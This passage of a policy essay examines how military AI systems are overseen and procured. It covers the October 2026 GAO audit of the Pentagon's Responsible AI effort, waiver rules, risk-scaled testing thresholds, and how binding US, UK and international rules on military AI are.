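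Commanders also need to know when to use this power. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members have to understand AI systems' limits because they will decide when to deploy them. For example, a commander who doesn't know that the recogniser fails in snow has no reason to stop using it when it snows.

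A legislature has the most power but is the least suited to catching a single bad update. On 21 September 2026, three US senators wrote that agencies had put faster AI adoption ahead of effective governance. Such a letter can lead to hearings or a new law, but it doesn't stop any system. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the Pentagon has plenty of senior leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

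One remedy is to require a signature before a release can go ahead. If releases proceed unless someone objects, an understaffed test office approves them by staying silent. With a required signature, the staff shortage instead causes a visible delay, and leaders have to choose between hiring testers and openly accepting the risk.

A force can also make a model easier to suspend than to restore. Any unit headquarters could suspend the recogniser, but only the official who approved it could restore it. A mistaken suspension would slow work for some hours. The same rule would be dangerous for a missile-defence system during an attack, because switching it off could kill the people it protects. For that kind of system, the programme should decide in advance which functions a crew may disable and which backup takes over.

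### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, is recent evidence on whether the Pentagon has the staff and structure for this work. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department also expects to speed up adoption. In 2022 the department adopted a plan with 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies must carry out much of the plan.

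Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts (45 percent) were still incomplete in April 2026, although this count treats major reforms and minor documents alike. The office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. The council in which services and agencies discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Officials from four organisations said cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. If the council lapses again, services could interpret the same guidance differently, with nobody quickly resolving the differences, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

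The department had reported 378 AI uses by February, or 126 for each of the division's three filled posts. The division doesn't approve every system, but three people can give only a few of those projects much help. GAO also reports that the office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the department moved it under the head of research and engineering. The office's warnings must now pass through one more level before reaching someone who could halt a programme in any of the services.

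The ten projects in GAO's survey, mentioned earlier for its answers on monitoring, came from ten different services, agencies and commands. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and other accounts give the main answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
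| Match between requirements and the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said no requirement matched |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

The tenets are six principles from a 2021 memorandum, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The four projects without matching requirements are a concern because later tests usually measure a system against its requirements. If the requirements omit monitoring, for example, a programme can pass every test without a plan to monitor the system.

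The answers about risk are easy to misread. The six teams that identified risks may have done their job, since almost any targeting system has some. The four that identified none may have simple, harmless projects or may not have looked. Without an audit, a "yes" on monitoring shows only that a team intends to do it.

Some of the written replies describe obstacles that more staff wouldn't remove. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post about the audit, reports that the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. It also reports that the Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A programme using such a model can't complete the data-acceptance check in the table and would need stronger independent tests instead.

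As GAO cautions, ten self-reported cases can't give a rate for the whole department. The cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 percent of all projects, or about 25 to 247 of the 378. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put more pressure on programmes to move fast. The audit is therefore good evidence that some projects have these gaps, but it is a poor guide to how common they are now. The staffing figures don't depend on the survey and are much more reliable.

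GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed by email to do both. KJZZ reports that the department had made neither change by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised, which is stronger evidence of delay.

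Neither recommendation would give anyone new authority to stop a system. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for what and another about staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Without that information, the department can't tell how many of the nine checkpoints it could staff.

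### Waivers and emergency fielding

A waiver lets a system pass a checkpoint without the usual evidence, which is sometimes the right choice. If drones attack a base every night and the only new defence has had two weeks of testing, soldiers may be safer with it than without it. Under the waiver powers described earlier, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board and the deputy secretary can't waive duties that Congress has put into law unless the law itself allows an exception.

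A good argument against having many checkpoints is that the delay could make military AI less useful. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), describes traditional procurement as a series of decisions that can take years or decades. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that companies develop AI products in weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advantage from new AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts.

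However, only five of the nine checkpoints come before first use, and a programme can prepare much of the evidence for them at the same time. It can also scale the scrutiny to the risk:

| Use | Evidence before fielding | Who approves | After fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts maintenance records | 29 failure-free trials | Programme manager | Occasional sample checks |
| Marks vehicles for an analyst | 299 failure-free trials in each of the most dangerous conditions, fewer in others, and a trial with analysts | Senior official outside the programme | Monthly audit |
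| Attacks without an analyst's confirmation | 299 failure-free trials in every condition, attempts to deceive the system and full legal review | The most senior officials | Audit of every attack that left usable evidence, and new tests for each version |

Passing 29 trials without a failure supports a claim of 90 percent reliability, and passing 299 supports 99 percent, both at 95 percent confidence. Matching the number of trials to the risk level works only if someone outside the programme assigns that level, because the programme manager saves time by choosing a low one. The level also has to be updated when the system's use changes. A language model that summarises maintenance reports is low risk until a unit starts pasting its summaries into target files, and then it needs the tests for targeting.

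Goussac and Boulanin say buyers face a difficult choice between waiting until a system firmly meets existing safety standards and revising those standards with new measures suited to AI. New measures make sense where the old tests don't work well for learned models. But a force that adopts them shouldn't quietly accept more errors, because errors are just as dangerous to people such as ambulance crews whichever tests were used.

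A waiver can limit the risk by stating what evidence is missing and restricting use to match. Suppose units need the recogniser in October, before anyone can test it in snow. A responsible waiver might let two units use it only on snow-free ground, with a second source for every proposed target. It would name the official who accepted the risk and expire after 60 days or at the first snowfall, whichever came first. The units would also record their results, which would provide some of the evidence the programme skipped.

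The main danger of a waiver is that it will be renewed repeatedly. Each extension looks small, but a 60-day waiver extended four times allows 300 days of use without the missing test. By the time it expires, units may also have given up the old way of working. After the first extension, a more senior official should have to sign any further ones, and the independent tester should report whether anyone has started to collect the evidence.

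### Which rules are binding

Many documents on military AI contain similar advice about testing and responsibility. They differ much more in whether anyone has to follow them.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binds states that have joined it | Precautions in attack and legal review of new weapons |
| US law on operational testing | Binds the Pentagon, for major programmes | A test report to Congress before full production |
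| US directive on autonomous weapons | Binds the department, which can grant waivers | Senior review, testing and legal review |
| US Responsible AI tenets | Department memorandum | Oversight, verification and monitoring |
| British directive on dependable AI | Binds the Ministry of Defence internally | Compliance with law and five principles |
| International declarations on military AI | Political commitments | Responsible development and use |
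| Research studies and toolkits | Advice | Practical steps for programmes |

The American tenets have less authority than their wording suggests. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 text is a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ. The January 2026 strategy added that Responsible AI should use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. That provision doesn't specify how accurate a model must be.

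Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its general rules for AI in a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, the ministry must develop and use AI in line with national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also covers safety, security and assurance across a system's life. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed its senior officer for responsible AI.

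These officers work inside the organisations that want the systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the governance, training and accountability that the ministry is building around them. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a related research tool. Suppliers can use the Defence AI Centre's public handbook for practitioners, which follows the system's life cycle. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important sign of how the ministry expects developers to prove their claims.

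Governments have also signed several international texts. Goussac and Boulanin list the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, and the Call to Action and Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to setting checkpoints. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it creates no legal duty, appoints no inspector and sets no error rate. The AutoPractices toolkit, from researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, is also voluntary, so nobody can compel a force to follow either one.

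### Turning advice into contract terms

A military can make some of this advice enforceable by writing it into a contract. Goussac and Boulanin identify two stages where this works best. The military can set explicit, testable requirements before companies bid, and then use the contract to establish what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures.

The requirement for the recogniser could specify 90 percent accuracy in snow. The contract could require the supplier to provide the date, place and ground cover of every training image, keep the tested version unchanged and give notice of every update. The ministry could withhold payment until its own testers had confirmed the accuracy in snow. A programme manager would then have a legal reason to refuse a summer-only dataset, which is a stronger basis for refusal than a principle about reliability.

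The SIPRI study also recommends that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. Companies could then design for these demands instead of rebuilding a finished product. But an enemy could use a published error rate in snow to decide when to move its vehicles. Governments could avoid this by publishing the test method and keeping the figures for each system only in the contract.

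Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, research literature, interviews and a closed workshop, but found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when speeding up procurement. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether better contracts prevent failures. They also say buyers need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. A ministry without its own snow images and staff to run the test would have to accept the supplier's figure, so the clause about accuracy in snow would add paperwork without providing a second check.
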